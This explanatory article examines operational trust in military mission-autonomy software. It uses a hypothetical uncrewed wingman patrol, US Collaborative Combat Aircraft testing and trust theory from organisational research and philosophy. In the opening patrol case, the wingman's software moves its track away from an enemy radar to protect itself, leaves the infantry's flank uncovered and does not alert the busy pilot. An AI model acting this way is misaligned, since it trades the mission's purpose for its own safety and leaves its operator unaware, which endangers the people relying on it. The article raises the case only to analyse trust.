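# Operational trust in military mission autonomy: what it means and how it differs from trust in technology generally

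## What is mission autonomy, and who has to trust it?

Mission autonomy is software that decides how an uncrewed vehicle will carry out an assigned task, such as a patrol, rather than only steering and stabilising the vehicle. Operational trust is trust in the people, machines and procedures that someone must depend on to carry out a mission. Armed forces have always had to judge how far to trust a new radar or a new lieutenant. Mission autonomy complicates this because the software is equipment but makes some of the choices a lieutenant would make.

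### The patrol case

In a hypothetical mission, a pilot is flying a crewed fighter with an uncrewed jet as her wingman, the aircraft that accompanies and supports the leader. Below them, an infantry company is moving along a valley. The pilot assigns the wingman a patrol area to the north, about sixty kilometres wide. Its instructions are to watch for aircraft coming from the north, report them to her, stay out of a corridor used by friendly helicopters, and fire only on her order. Then she turns to identifying several unknown radar contacts in the east.

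Ten minutes later an enemy air-defence radar switches on near the western edge of the box. The wingman's software moves the patrol track eastward, out of the radar's reach. The aircraft is safer there, but its sensors now cover the western end of the box poorly, and an attacker from that end would reach the infantry soonest. The pilot is busy and does not notice the move for several minutes.

The move may or may not have been a good one. A human wingman might have done the same, stayed and taken the risk, or called the pilot to ask.

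### Remote control, automation and mission autonomy

Under remote control, a person continuously flies the wingman through a data link. The pilot could turn to the eastern contacts only if somebody else were flying the wingman, and that person would have to deal with the enemy radar.

An automated wingman can fly with nobody at the controls. Planners load a racetrack of waypoints before take-off, and the autopilot follows it. If a radar switches on, the wingman keeps flying the racetrack into danger unless a planner foresaw the radar and wrote a rule for it. A wingman with mission autonomy has the mission's area, purpose and limits in its software. It computes a track from them, and computes another when the situation changes. NASA's definitions draw the same distinction. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) quotes its definition of automation, which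 refers to "a pre-planned set of instructions", while NASA defines autonomy in terms of the capacity to achieve goals while operating independently of external control.

The boundary is blurry, because a long enough list of rules begins to look like choosing, and mission software is itself code that engineers wrote. The practical difference is whether anyone settled the manoeuvre beforehand. The pilot can know where a wingman flying the racetrack will be at minute twelve. With mission autonomy, she knows the wingman's task and what it must not do, but she must accept that it may be somewhere she did not expect.

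A machine can also have a lot of autonomy in one part of flying and very little in another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aviation scale that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (autonomous), with levels defined separately for several pilot tasks: keeping control and avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, managing the aircraft's systems, and making tactical and strategic decisions. An ordinary autopilot does much of the controlling and navigating but makes no tactical decisions. The eastward move in the patrol case is a small tactical decision, and a pilot who is happy to let software hold altitude may feel differently about letting it make that move.

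Hobbs and colleagues describe autonomy as authority that people give a machine within limits. They were writing about spacecraft for a partnership of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office. Older technology readiness scales assumed a human controller who had values and understood context. Hobbs and colleagues argue that without that controller, a readiness scale needs a second dimension for trust.

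### How close the case is to real aircraft

The nearest real counterpart is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a US Air Force programme for uncrewed jets that fly missions alongside crewed fighters. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that at the start of December 2026 two designs were in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury, and that the Air Force expected them to enter service around the end of the decade. The Air Force buys the mission software separately. According to its June 2026 announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six companies may supply the software, three of them have funding to compete, and a primary supplier is due to be chosen by summer 2027.

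Pilots have already given uncrewed jets orders much like the one in the patrol case. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a flight in which an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet, to fly combat air patrols and run simulated engagements. The pilot also had it adjust waypoints, which is closer to automation, so a single sortie can mix automation and autonomy. In October 2026 another F-22 pilot sent broad tactical instructions to a Fury and left the aircraft "to work out how to carry them out", according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. An operator can also oversee an aircraft from the ground. Oxford (2026), in *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*, reported that one person did so with a Vengeance for four hours while software from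 Collins Aerospace generated the piloting commands.

These accounts come from the Air Force and from companies selling the software. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* points out that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres the Fury performed in October. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much the software decided, because an instruction to patrol may leave it many possible flight paths or almost none.

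The pilot can delegate only part of the use of weapons. Both CCA designs fired a missile at a digital target during 2026, the Fury in July and the Vengeance in November, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). The US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides on release. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, as saying that the aircraft can run the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the human sets the bounds and decides to fire while software performs the steps in between, though much then depends on how wide the bounds are. In the patrol case, the pilot delegates no use of weapons, only where the wingman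 flies, where its sensors point and when it reports, but errors in these tasks could still get the infantry killed.

She also has good reason to look away. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said in December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. Trevithick notes past proposals for three to eight uncrewed aircraft per crewed fighter. If a pilot had to check every wingman's track continuously, the aircraft would add to her work instead of reducing it.

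### The people whose trust is at issue

The pilot is the most visible of several people who depend on the wingman. For space missions, Hobbs and colleagues list four "trustor communities": the technology's proponents, the engineers and testers, the operators who decide when and how much to use it, and the consumers who want the results. The list for the patrol is slightly different because there are two kinds of operator, a pilot and a commander, and somebody in authority must approve the software before either can use it.

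| Who | What they have to decide | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Whether to look away from the wingman, and for how long | Her life, if an attacker comes through the gap or the wingman flies into her |
| Mission commander | Whether to count the northern box as covered when placing other aircraft | The mission and the people under command, for whom the commander must answer |
| Tester | Whether the evidence shows that the software can patrol safely | Aircraft and people on the test range, and a professional reputation if the finding proves wrong |
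| Approving authority | Which uses to permit, and with what limits | Lives across every squadron that flies the software, and the office itself after a bad approval |
| Troops on the ground | Usually nothing | Their lives |

They have different reasons to accept or reject the software, depending on what they stand to lose. A tester who passes bad software may read about it in an accident report, but one who rejects sound software will probably never hear of the harm to the squadron that went without it. Either mistake can endanger the pilot, because flying without a wingman against a larger force is also dangerous. Two careful people could therefore understand the same test results and still disagree about whether to use the aircraft.

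The infantry have the most to lose and the least information, and they may not even know that the jet to the north is uncrewed. They are exposed to its software, but can hardly be said to trust it. If they trust anyone, it is likely to be the pilot or the air force that sent her. Their safety then depends on her judgement of the machine.

Suppliers also have a financial stake in pilots' opinions of their software. The US Air Force says it will pay the full licence fee for mission software only if the product gives operators what they need, and that pilots' feedback and combat performance will help determine the amount. This incentive is sensible as long as pilots' opinions reflect the software's quality, which can't be assumed.

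### Six terms, applied to the patrol

The pilot is the trustor (the one who trusts), and the wingman's mission software is the trustee (the person, machine or organisation trusted). Her trust is her willingness, given what she expects of the software, to let a serious loss depend on what it does in the northern box.

Reliance is the act of depending on the wingman, as when the pilot turns to the eastern contacts and leaves the box to it. She can do this without trusting it. Hobbs and colleagues cite research suggesting that operators under very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it, and a pilot with five unknown contacts on her display is in roughly that position.

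Trustworthiness is a property of the software and does not depend on her opinion of it. Hobbs and colleagues adopt a definition of trustworthiness as "the real competency of a system to perform functions", given how much authority the system has and what its actions could lead to. By that definition, the wingman might be trustworthy as a lookout but become untrustworthy, even with the same code, once someone also lets it set the limits of its own patrol area.

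Assurance is the approving authority's justified confidence that the software is trustworthy enough for a specified use, here patrols of this kind. That confidence must rest on evidence, so a commander's hunch that the wingmen are good would not count, even if it were right. In NASA's procedure, as Hobbs and colleagues summarise it, certification is an audit in which a certifying authority receives the body of evidence, from testing and other work, that the design is fit to fly.

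### Why "do they trust it?" has no answer yet

If a visitor asks the squadron whether it trusts its uncrewed wingmen, the pilot might say yes, thinking of patrols, while the tester might say no, thinking of patrols under jamming, which the test programme has not yet covered. They are answering different questions, so their answers don't conflict.

Even a single trustor's trust depends on the task. The pilot may trust the wingman to watch a block of airspace forty kilometres away but not want it in close formation, where a small error would make the two aircraft collide.

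Conditions matter as much, as shown by the US military's method of grading risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with its severity. In the matrix that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, a failure of "occasional" likelihood is a low risk if the consequences are negligible, medium if they are marginal, serious if they are critical and high if they are catastrophic. If the software occasionally leaves a gap like the one at the western end of the box, the risk is low over an empty test range, where the consequences are negligible. The same software, with the same failure rate, is a high risk over the valley if a gap there could be catastrophic because an attacker is nearby and a company of infantry is underneath. Hobbs and colleagues regard willingness to be vulnerable as analogous to willingness to accept risk, so a pilot could reasonably trust the wingman over the range and not over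 the valley. The matrix grades only the hazard, however, and two pilots may choose differently when the grade is the same.

The "it" in the question needs defining, because the mission software in an aircraft can change. The Air Force requires its suppliers to build to a common, government-owned software architecture, so that it can update mission software quickly and move it between airframes. A pilot may fly with the same drone as last week but have to trust different software. In October the Air Force gave no details of the software that had carried out the F-22 pilot's instructions. Shield AI later said it was its Hivemind product, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

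Some people trust machines more than others do. Hobbs and colleagues call this tendency dispositional trust, and distinguish it from trust that depends on the situation and trust that a user learns through experience with a particular system. A pilot who is generally trusting may still lose trust in one aircraft's software after watching it make too many strange turns.

To have a definite answer, the question would have to be much more specific, such as whether this pilot trusts this version of the software to hold this patrol area with an enemy radar active, the data link working and infantry below. The October flight provides evidence on only part of that question. One F-22 pilot gave orders to one Fury in simulated combat tasks, and the pilot's willingness to do so does not show whether she, or anyone else, would look away over the valley.

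## What does it mean to define trust as willingness to be vulnerable?

Most research on trust starts from a definition that the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They wanted to explain why an employee would trust a particular manager, or a manager a particular employee, but the definition soon spread to other fields. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of why people do or don't depend on automated systems, called it the most widely used and accepted definition of trust. Springer, Schommer and Jones (2017), three US officers writing about operations that combine several armed services, list it among their starting points in *Trust*.

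Mayer and colleagues define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, and it must hold whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party.

### The definition, clause by clause

The definition fits people best, so consider the case where a lieutenant new to the squadron, rather than software, is flying the patrol in the northern box. The pilot must decide whether to leave the patrol to him while she sorts out the contacts in the east.

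Mayer and colleagues distinguish strictly between being willing to take a risk, which is trust, and then taking it. If the pilot is ready to leave the north to the lieutenant and bad weather then stops the mission, she still trusted him, even though she never risked anything.

Being vulnerable means having something important to lose, so being able to predict someone is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff can predict him perfectly, so they are less likely to tell him anything. A lieutenant who turned for home whenever an enemy radar came on would be just as predictable. The pilot could plan for his retreat, but she wouldn't rely on him to protect the infantry's flank.

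The truster's expectation has to concern another party. A farmer who plants a crop is gambling on rain, but by this definition he does not trust the weather, because there is nobody he could make himself vulnerable to. He does not trust the forecasters to make it rain either, since they only supply information.

The action must be specific and must matter to her. If asked "Do you trust them?", Mayer and colleagues would ask "trust them to do what?" Here the answer is to hold the patrol area and report what he sees.

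The clause about monitoring and control deals with people who cooperate without trusting each other. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. He seems to trust the colleague, but he has little to fear. Similarly, the pilot might leave the north to the lieutenant only because a controller on the ground is watching him and will correct any mistake at once. If she lost contact with the controller, she would start checking on the lieutenant herself.

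### The model, from first impression to outcome

Mayer and colleagues' model begins with the trustor's propensity to trust and ends with the outcome of her actions, with trust in between. Propensity is a stable trait, much like the dispositional trust in machines mentioned earlier. Before the pilot knows anything about the lieutenant, her propensity determines how far she trusts him. It still matters later, because a trusting person may give more weight to the same good evidence. But propensity can't explain why she trusts one lieutenant and not another, so the model also includes her view of the lieutenant.

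That view has three parts. Perceived ability is her estimate of his skills for this task. He may be an excellent navigator but poor at judging which radar contacts are hostile. Her estimate can also fall when the enemy begins jamming, even if he hasn't changed. Perceived benevolence is how much she thinks he wants to do her good, apart from any benefit to himself. Perceived integrity is her sense that he keeps to principles she finds acceptable, which requires more than consistency because a man can be consistently selfish.

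A person can have some of the three parts without the others. Mayer and colleagues describe a capable manager who is devoted to one employee but deals dishonestly with others, and they leave open whether that employee will trust him. A squadron might have the same problem with a lieutenant who is loyal to his flight leader but lies to the maintenance crews about how he has treated the aircraft. The flight leader may count on his loyalty, or she may wonder when he will start lying to her. According to Mayer and colleagues, her response would depend partly on her propensity to trust.

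They also expect integrity to matter most early on, because the pilot can learn about the lieutenant's integrity from other people before she has flown with him. Evidence of benevolence takes longer to collect, so benevolence should matter more as she gets to know him. Springer and colleagues make a similar point using a distinction from a study of small military teams. Person-based trust comes from direct dealings with someone, while category-based trust comes from seeing that he belongs to a group one already trusts. On the lieutenant's first morning, the pilot may know little about him except the reputation of the unit that trained him. In the 1995 model, that reputation would count as early evidence about his ability and integrity.

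Later research gives this part of the model some support. Hobbs and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which ability, benevolence and integrity each helped to predict trust independently of the other two.

Propensity and the three perceptions together produce a level of trust. The pilot then compares it with the risk she perceives in the situation. Mayer and colleagues use "perceived risk" in a narrow sense, for the likely gains and losses apart from anything to do with the trustee. In the patrol case, it would include the chance of an attack from the north and how exposed the infantry are, but not the lieutenant's skill, which has already gone into her trust. The rule is simple:

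trust > perceived risk → she takes the risk

trust < perceived risk → she does not

In the model's terms, though not in everyday speech, her trust in the lieutenant may be the same on the empty range as in the valley, and only the perceived risk has changed.

She takes the risk when she turns her attention to the east. Mayer and colleagues call this kind of act "risk taking in relationship", to distinguish it from gambles on things like rain. The form varies with the situation. A supervisor who trusts an employee may hand over an important account, for example, and an employee who trusts a supervisor may neglect part of the official job to help with a project, expecting the supervisor to take that into account at appraisal time.

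The last part of Mayer and colleagues' model is feedback. A good outcome improves the pilot's view of the lieutenant's ability, benevolence or integrity, a bad one damages it, and her trust changes as a result. Other researchers had proposed that outcomes change trust directly. The difference matters when she has to decide what to let him do next. Suppose he left a gap in the west. If he misread his display, she has learned something about his ability at one task. But she may hesitate to trust him with anything if he had promised to stay and then quietly moved to protect himself.

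The feedback can also mislead her. If he leaves the gap and no attacker comes, the patrol still ends well, and she may think better of him for it.

### Two other definitions

*Not So Different After All* (Rousseau et al., 1998) reviews how several disciplines, including psychology, sociology and economics, use the word "trust". It argues that they agree that trust requires perceived risk and interdependence, meaning that one party can't get what it wants without the other. It defines trust as a psychological state comprising "the intention to accept vulnerability", based on positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. *what is trust* (2011), a blog post of notes on the article, adds that trust in this sense is a condition that can cause or result from behaviours and choices, but is not itself a behaviour or choice. So the pilot might come to trust the lieutenant because circumstances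 once forced her to depend on him.

This is close to the 1995 definition, but it has no clause about monitoring and doesn't require the expectation to be about a particular action. A pilot may be confident that the lieutenant means well and will do something sensible about an enemy radar, without knowing what. She can trust him on that basis under Rousseau and colleagues' definition, but Mayer and colleagues' definition requires her to expect a particular action from him. When a subordinate has a purpose and chooses his own method, the looser wording may describe the superior's trust better.

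Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automated system. Mayer and colleagues treat vulnerability as something the trustor is willing to accept, whereas Lee and See treat it as a feature of the situation, so the pilot may be vulnerable in the north whether she accepts it or not. Her trust is her attitude that the lieutenant will help, and she could hold that attitude and still refuse to look away.

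Some later writers combine the two approaches. *A Theoretical Framework for Trust in Automation Considering its Relationship* quotes a definition of trust as the attitude of a user "to be willing to be vulnerable". This wording leaves unclear whether someone who thinks highly of a system but does not intend to use it trusts it.

### Belief, attitude, intention or act

Lee and See use a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to sort out the competing definitions. Beliefs are a person's information about something. An attitude is a partly emotional evaluation of those beliefs. Attitudes lead to intentions, which lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

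| If trust is | The pilot trusts the lieutenant when | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | She thinks he can hold the patrol near an enemy radar | Gaps or errors in what she has heard about him |
| An attitude | She feels favourable about his covering the north | Her general disposition towards other people |
| An intention | She means to leave the north to him | Her workload, and her confidence in doing the job herself |
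| An act | She turns east and stops watching | Lack of time, or lack of any alternative |

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, not an intention or an act, because intentions and acts depend on many things besides the trustee. An overloaded pilot may decide to let a lieutenant she thinks little of watch the north. Another pilot who thinks highly of him may keep watching it herself because she is even more sure of her own ability. If trust were an intention, the first pilot would trust the lieutenant more than the second, for reasons that have nothing to do with him. Acts are even further removed from trust, since operators may trust an automated system and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on.

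It still makes sense to define trust as the intention, because even a favorable opinion doesn't commit the pilot to anything. A mission commander who is counting on her to deal with the east needs to know whether she is prepared to look away from the north. Mayer and colleagues build their definition around exposure to loss for a related reason. They think earlier writers blurred trust with confidence and predictability by leaving out the willingness to take a risk.

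Other researchers do treat trust as an act. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, describe a behavioural tradition that views trust as rational choice, such as a decision to cooperate in a game, alongside a psychological tradition that studies expectations, intentions and feelings. Choices have the advantage of being observable, unlike willingness. But Mayer and colleagues point out that people may act as if they trust for other reasons. For example, someone may be unable to avoid a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who cooperates in that situation may look trusting but have some other motive.

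Calling the act "trust" also means that trust can't explain the act. The squadron learns something from "She left the north to him because she trusted him" if trust is a state of mind. If trust is simply leaving the north to him, the sentence means that she did it because she did it. Whether trust is defined as an attitude or an intention matters less, as long as nobody measures one and reports the other.

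### Three hard cases

Suppose the pilot can call the lieutenant back at any moment. The clause about monitoring and control can then be read in two ways. Under the looser reading, she can trust him whether or not she can override him. Under the stricter one, her willingness must not depend on that power, so she trusts him only if she would leave the north to him even with the radio dead. The stricter reading fits better with the case of the employee and the powerful manager, in which Mayer and colleagues do not count cooperation as trust.

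Having an override is also different from monitoring closely enough to use it. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as evidence that someone is not taking the risk, and would reverse-score it in a measure of risk-taking. A pilot who checks the lieutenant's track every ten seconds has hardly left the north to him. If she doesn't look for five minutes, she has left it to him, because she can call him back only if she notices the trouble in time. Constant checking can also keep trust from growing, since she may attribute the lieutenant's good conduct to being watched. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that an employee may take surveillance as a sign of distrust and retaliate, which gives the supervisor a reason to continue it.

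A retired pilot who reads about the patrol in a newspaper might say she would trust the lieutenant with her life. She has nothing at stake, but she may be telling the truth, since Mayer and colleagues write that "One does not need to risk anything in order to trust". Yet their definition also refers to an action that is important to the trustor, and nothing the lieutenant does over the valley will affect her. Her statement can only be about what she would do if she depended on him. For a pilot who is due to fly with him tomorrow, that is a real disposition, which the flight will test. For someone who will never depend on him, it is hard to tell apart from a belief that he is good at his job. Lee and See take the firmer view that trust is not a consideration unless the trustor depends on the trustee for something related to her goals, which seems the better answer for the retired pilot.

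A pilot in a simulator falls somewhere between the two. If the lieutenant leaves a gap, she loses at most a good grade, so she risks little by looking away from him there, even if she would be willing to do it over the valley.

The definition works least well when a failure mainly harms someone other than the person who trusts. A commander at a distant headquarters counts the north as covered because the lieutenant is there. If the lieutenant fails, the infantry may die and the commander may face an inquiry. Blame is enough to make a person vulnerable in the 1995 article, where a supervisor who hands over an important account risks "repercussions if the employee mishandles" it. Hobbs and colleagues report a list from MITRE, a US research organisation, of what different people have at risk from an automated system, from a researcher's reputation to the safety and property of the surrounding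 community. The definition could apply to everyone on the list, since each is vulnerable to something, but facing an inquiry is a much smaller loss than the deaths of a company of infantry.

One reply is that the loss only has to be important to the trustor, and needn't be an injury to the trustor's own body or career. A commander who cares about the infantry therefore has a great deal to lose. This is reasonable, but it has the awkward result that a commander can look more trusting to an observer because he cares less. If a second commander has the same opinion of the lieutenant but would mind only the inquiry, he perceives less risk, because less of what could go wrong matters to him. He therefore needs less trust to cross the threshold for delegating, and will delegate sooner than the commander who cares.

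Mayer and colleagues model one trustor and one trustee, so their model leaves out the infantry. The indifferent commander is better described as willing to make other people vulnerable.

### Objections to the definition

The 1995 model has a problem in how it compares the pilot's willingness to be vulnerable with perceived risk. If her willingness already takes account of how dangerous the valley is, the comparison counts the danger twice. If it doesn't, her willingness begins to look like a good opinion of the lieutenant, which is roughly what Lee and See mean by an attitude. Perhaps the best solution is to treat trust as something like a credit limit, meaning the most risk she would accept from this person on this task. A bank can set a customer's limit before it knows what he will buy, and the limit is more than a good opinion of him because it sets how much the bank is prepared to lose.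 This reading fits Mayer and colleagues' remark that the amount of trust affects how much risk a person will take.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, propose a different solution in *Trust Us*. They think the two camps mostly disagree about how to use the word "trust". A driver may say he trusts his navigation system, which expresses an attitude, but still take his usual road to work, which shows his intention. Wisniewski and colleagues call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep "trust" for the intention. A person weighs perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk and decides whether to trust in that situation.

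This changes the model it is meant to save. Mayer and colleagues compare *trust* with perceived risk, and treat perceived trustworthiness as one of the causes of trust. Wisniewski and colleagues instead compare perceived trustworthiness with perceived risk, and they use "perceived risk" to mean the risk of doing without the system. A higher perceived risk therefore makes the pilot less likely to leave the north to her wingman in the first model, but more likely to trust him in the second. Using one term for both risks is confusing, since she may hesitate because the valley is dangerous and still delegate because nobody else can deal with the east.

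Another objection is that habit can remove the awareness of risk that the definition requires. Mayer and colleagues require the trustor to recognise the risk, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. Someone who leaves home unarmed every morning without considering an alternative is confident, while someone who considers the alternatives and goes ahead despite the chance of disappointment is trusting. But after two hundred sorties with the same wingman, a pilot may no longer consider that he could fail. By this distinction, her trust has become confidence at the point when most people would say she trusts him completely. Luhmann allowed that trust can become routine too, so the distinction isn't sharp. A defender of the definition could also say that she would recognise the risk if asked, but that weakens the requirement considerably.

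Mayer and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their model. It covers relationships within organisations and may not apply to other relationships. It also describes trust in only one direction and was not designed to show how trust becomes mutual. The lieutenant also has to trust the pilot, for instance to come to his aid if the attackers turn on him.

They also limit the definition to trust in an identifiable party that the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition", or a will of its own, toward the trustor. The lieutenant clearly meets this condition, but it is much less clear that the wingman's software does. Lee and See leave the condition out, so they can speak of trust in an autopilot.

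## How does trust in technology differ from trust in a person?

If software replaces the lieutenant as the pilot's wingman on the northern patrol, she can still judge how well it patrols. She cannot judge its goodwill or principles, as she could the lieutenant's, because it has none. Researchers have disagreed about what she should look for instead, and about whether her attitude to the software still counts as trust.

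### Functionality, helpfulness and reliability

Friedman, Kahn and Howe wrote in 2000 that "People trust people, not technology". In *Trust in Technology* (2009), McKnight, Carter and Clay called this position extreme. They point out that a pilot might naturally say she trusts her radar to keep her from hitting another aircraft in bad visibility. She depends on the radar and will suffer if it fails, so she is vulnerable to it even though it has no will of its own.

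They also compare machines with brain surgeons. Almost every surgeon tries to operate well, so a patient relies mainly on the surgeon's skill. They argue that if believing in a surgeon's competence is a form of trust, so is believing in a machine's. But the patient can focus on skill only because she takes the surgeon's good intentions for granted, and a machine has no intentions.

McKnight and colleagues replace the three beliefs in the 1995 model with beliefs that make sense for a product. Functionality replaces ability, and is the belief that the technology has the features the user needs. Helpfulness replaces benevolence, and is the belief that the technology provides adequate and responsive help. Reliability replaces integrity, and is the belief that it consistently works properly.

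| Belief about the lieutenant | Belief about the software | What the pilot might ask about the software |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Functionality | Can it plan a patrol that covers the whole northern box? |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness | Does it warn her clearly and in time when it leaves a gap? |
| Integrity | Reliability | Does it respond to the same radar in the same way every time? |

Helpfulness and benevolence are the loosest match. By helpfulness, McKnight and colleagues mean something like a help menu, whereas a benevolent lieutenant might notice a danger to the pilot that nobody had told him to look for. Reliability also leaves out part of integrity, because software that always abandoned the infantry to save the aircraft would still be perfectly reliable.

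The framework also includes dispositional trust, which is a user's general tendency to trust technology, and beliefs about a product's surroundings. Users may feel comfortable with a product because they know similar ones, or because it comes with contracts, guarantees and technical support. On her first flight with the wingman, the pilot might rely mostly on her experience with autopilots and on the Air Force's approval of the software.

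To develop a questionnaire, McKnight and colleagues surveyed students on systems development courses who were using Oracle Developer, a set of programming tools. The students rated statements such as "Oracle Developer is not going to fail me". All 172 enrolled students took part, and 148 gave complete enough answers to analyse. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to questions on the same topic agree, was between 0.91 and 0.97 for the eight topics, out of a maximum of 1.

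Questions can draw closely matching answers and still measure the wrong thing, so McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011) ran three further tests of their measures in *Trust in a specific technology*. They checked whether answers about the same belief were correlated, whether answers about different beliefs were distinct, and whether the beliefs related to other variables as the theory predicted. They concluded that the measures were valid and that trust in technology could be distinguished from trust in people.

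But the students had little at stake. The 2009 questionnaire asked whether they could depend on the software for "an important class assignment", and the worst likely result was a poor mark. The pilot has to decide whether to depend on software that can move her wingman away from the infantry.

### When technology seems human

People may also apply human standards to technology. In *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, Lankton and McKnight asked Facebook users about three beliefs normally held about people and three normally held about technology. A statistical model that treated all six as separate fitted the answers best. The users apparently distinguished Facebook's integrity from its reliability, for example.

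Tripp, McKnight and Lankton proposed in *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* that the beliefs a researcher should ask about depend on how human the technology seems. They classed Facebook as high in humanness, an online recommendation agent as intermediate, and the database program Microsoft Access as low. They expected beliefs about benevolence and integrity to influence users more when the technology seemed more human.

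*Technology, Humanness, and Trust* (Lankton, McKnight and Tripp, 2015) tested the idea in two studies. The first compared two technologies that differed in humanness. Human-like beliefs had stronger effects on user outcomes for the more human technology, while system-like beliefs had stronger effects for the other. The second study examined why one technology seemed more human. The two differed in social presence, meaning the sense of dealing with somebody, and in the kinds of social interaction they made possible.

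These results concern users' perceptions, and a product doesn't have integrity just because users perceive it. Facebook is also an odd test of whether people treat a machine as human, because its users interact with other people there and may have been thinking partly of their friends or of the company.

Still, the finding suggests a risk for the wingman. If its designers give it a calm voice that says "I've got the north covered", the pilot may start judging it as she would the lieutenant, by whether it seems to be looking out for her. The voice could then change how much she trusts the software, even if the software patrols no better or worse than before.

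### Can a machine betray anyone?

The philosopher Annette Baier gave the best-known reason for denying that people trust machines at all. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she distinguished trust from mere reliance. Someone who trusted another person can feel betrayed when let down, while someone who merely relied on them is disappointed. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could tell the time by them. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been late, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on any goodwill towards them.

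By this standard, the pilot relies on her wingman's software as Kant's neighbours relied on him. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, explain that moral considerations do not influence what technology does, so it cannot betray someone who trusts it as a person can. Some writers would therefore call technology reliable but never trustworthy.

The patrol case shows why the distinction matters. If the lieutenant moves east to save himself and says nothing, the pilot can reasonably resent it, because the lieutenant knew the infantry depended on him and put himself first. In the original case, the software also moved the aircraft east to keep it safe, which left the same gap and put the infantry in the same danger. The pilot may be just as angry, but it would make no sense for her to accuse the software of cowardice.

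She could accuse the people behind the software of betraying her. Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality of trust", in which a user depends on the technology and also trusts its supplier. If the supplier knew the software left gaps near enemy radars and hid the test results, the supplier betrayed her. A squadron officer who loaded an untested version without telling her would have betrayed her too.

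Some evidence suggests that users think this way. In *Same Same But Different?*, Söllner surveyed 234 students while a European university was introducing a new information system. The data supported his claim that users distinguish trust in a system from trust in its provider, and that both matter to the provider's success. In *Trust in Technology*, Thatcher, Arsal and McKnight (2004) found that beliefs about a vendor influenced people's willingness to depend on its technology.

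But trust in the wingman can't simply be trust in its makers. Duenser and Douglas note that people use products from companies they distrust, sometimes because the product works well or because their employer gives them no choice. Conversely, the pilot may be sure that the engineers are honest and careful but still refuse to look away from the northern box, because such engineers can write software that patrols badly.

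The duality of trust also doesn't really answer Baier. Under it, a person could betray the pilot, but in the northern box she is still only relying on the software. If everyone involved did careful work and the software still makes a bad move, she has nobody to resent.

Whether to call a pilot's reliance on software "trust" is partly a choice of words. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, she can trust software. Baier's distinction between trust and reliance is still useful because it shows where the pilot can reasonably expect loyalty. Duenser and Douglas warn that treating an AI system as a moral agent can let its developers avoid responsibility for what they made.

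### Predicting the software and understanding it

Reliability may be all a pilot needs from an ordinary autopilot. In *“Trust but Verify”* (2018), Heather Roff and David Danks argue that reliability is not enough for autonomous weapons. The British training card *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, made with the defence laboratory Dstl, summarises their argument.

Roff and Danks distinguish trust based on predictability from interpersonal trust. The first depends on a system behaving consistently, while the second requires understanding the trustee's values, beliefs and dispositions. Predictability works for simple tools that follow set rules in a well-defined environment. However, a system that adapts to war will do things its operators have not seen before, so they need some idea of why it acts as it does.

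The wingman's eastward move fits this argument. Past flights may never have encountered that radar in that place, so the pilot may have no record of how the software responded to it. She could still have predicted the move if she had known how much weight the software gave the aircraft's safety relative to the coverage of the box. For software, "values" may mean only priorities that engineers wrote or that emerged in training, and the pilot can know these without believing that the software cares about anything.

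Roff and Danks think this understanding is hard to obtain because of how armed forces buy equipment, train people to use it and deploy it. The pilot may have trained with the lieutenant for months and know what he does when two of his orders conflict. She is more likely to receive the software as a finished product with instructions. Roff and Danks propose training that teaches operators how a system makes decisions, designs that operators can understand, and continuing evaluation after deployment.

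Britain has since adopted similar rules. The training card links the three proposals to JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 guidance on dependable AI. The guidance requires suitably qualified and experienced staff, asks for systems whose behaviour operators can understand, and requires assessment throughout a system's life. Testing is still needed to show whether a pilot who has taken the course can predict what the wingman will do next when its behaviour is unfamiliar.

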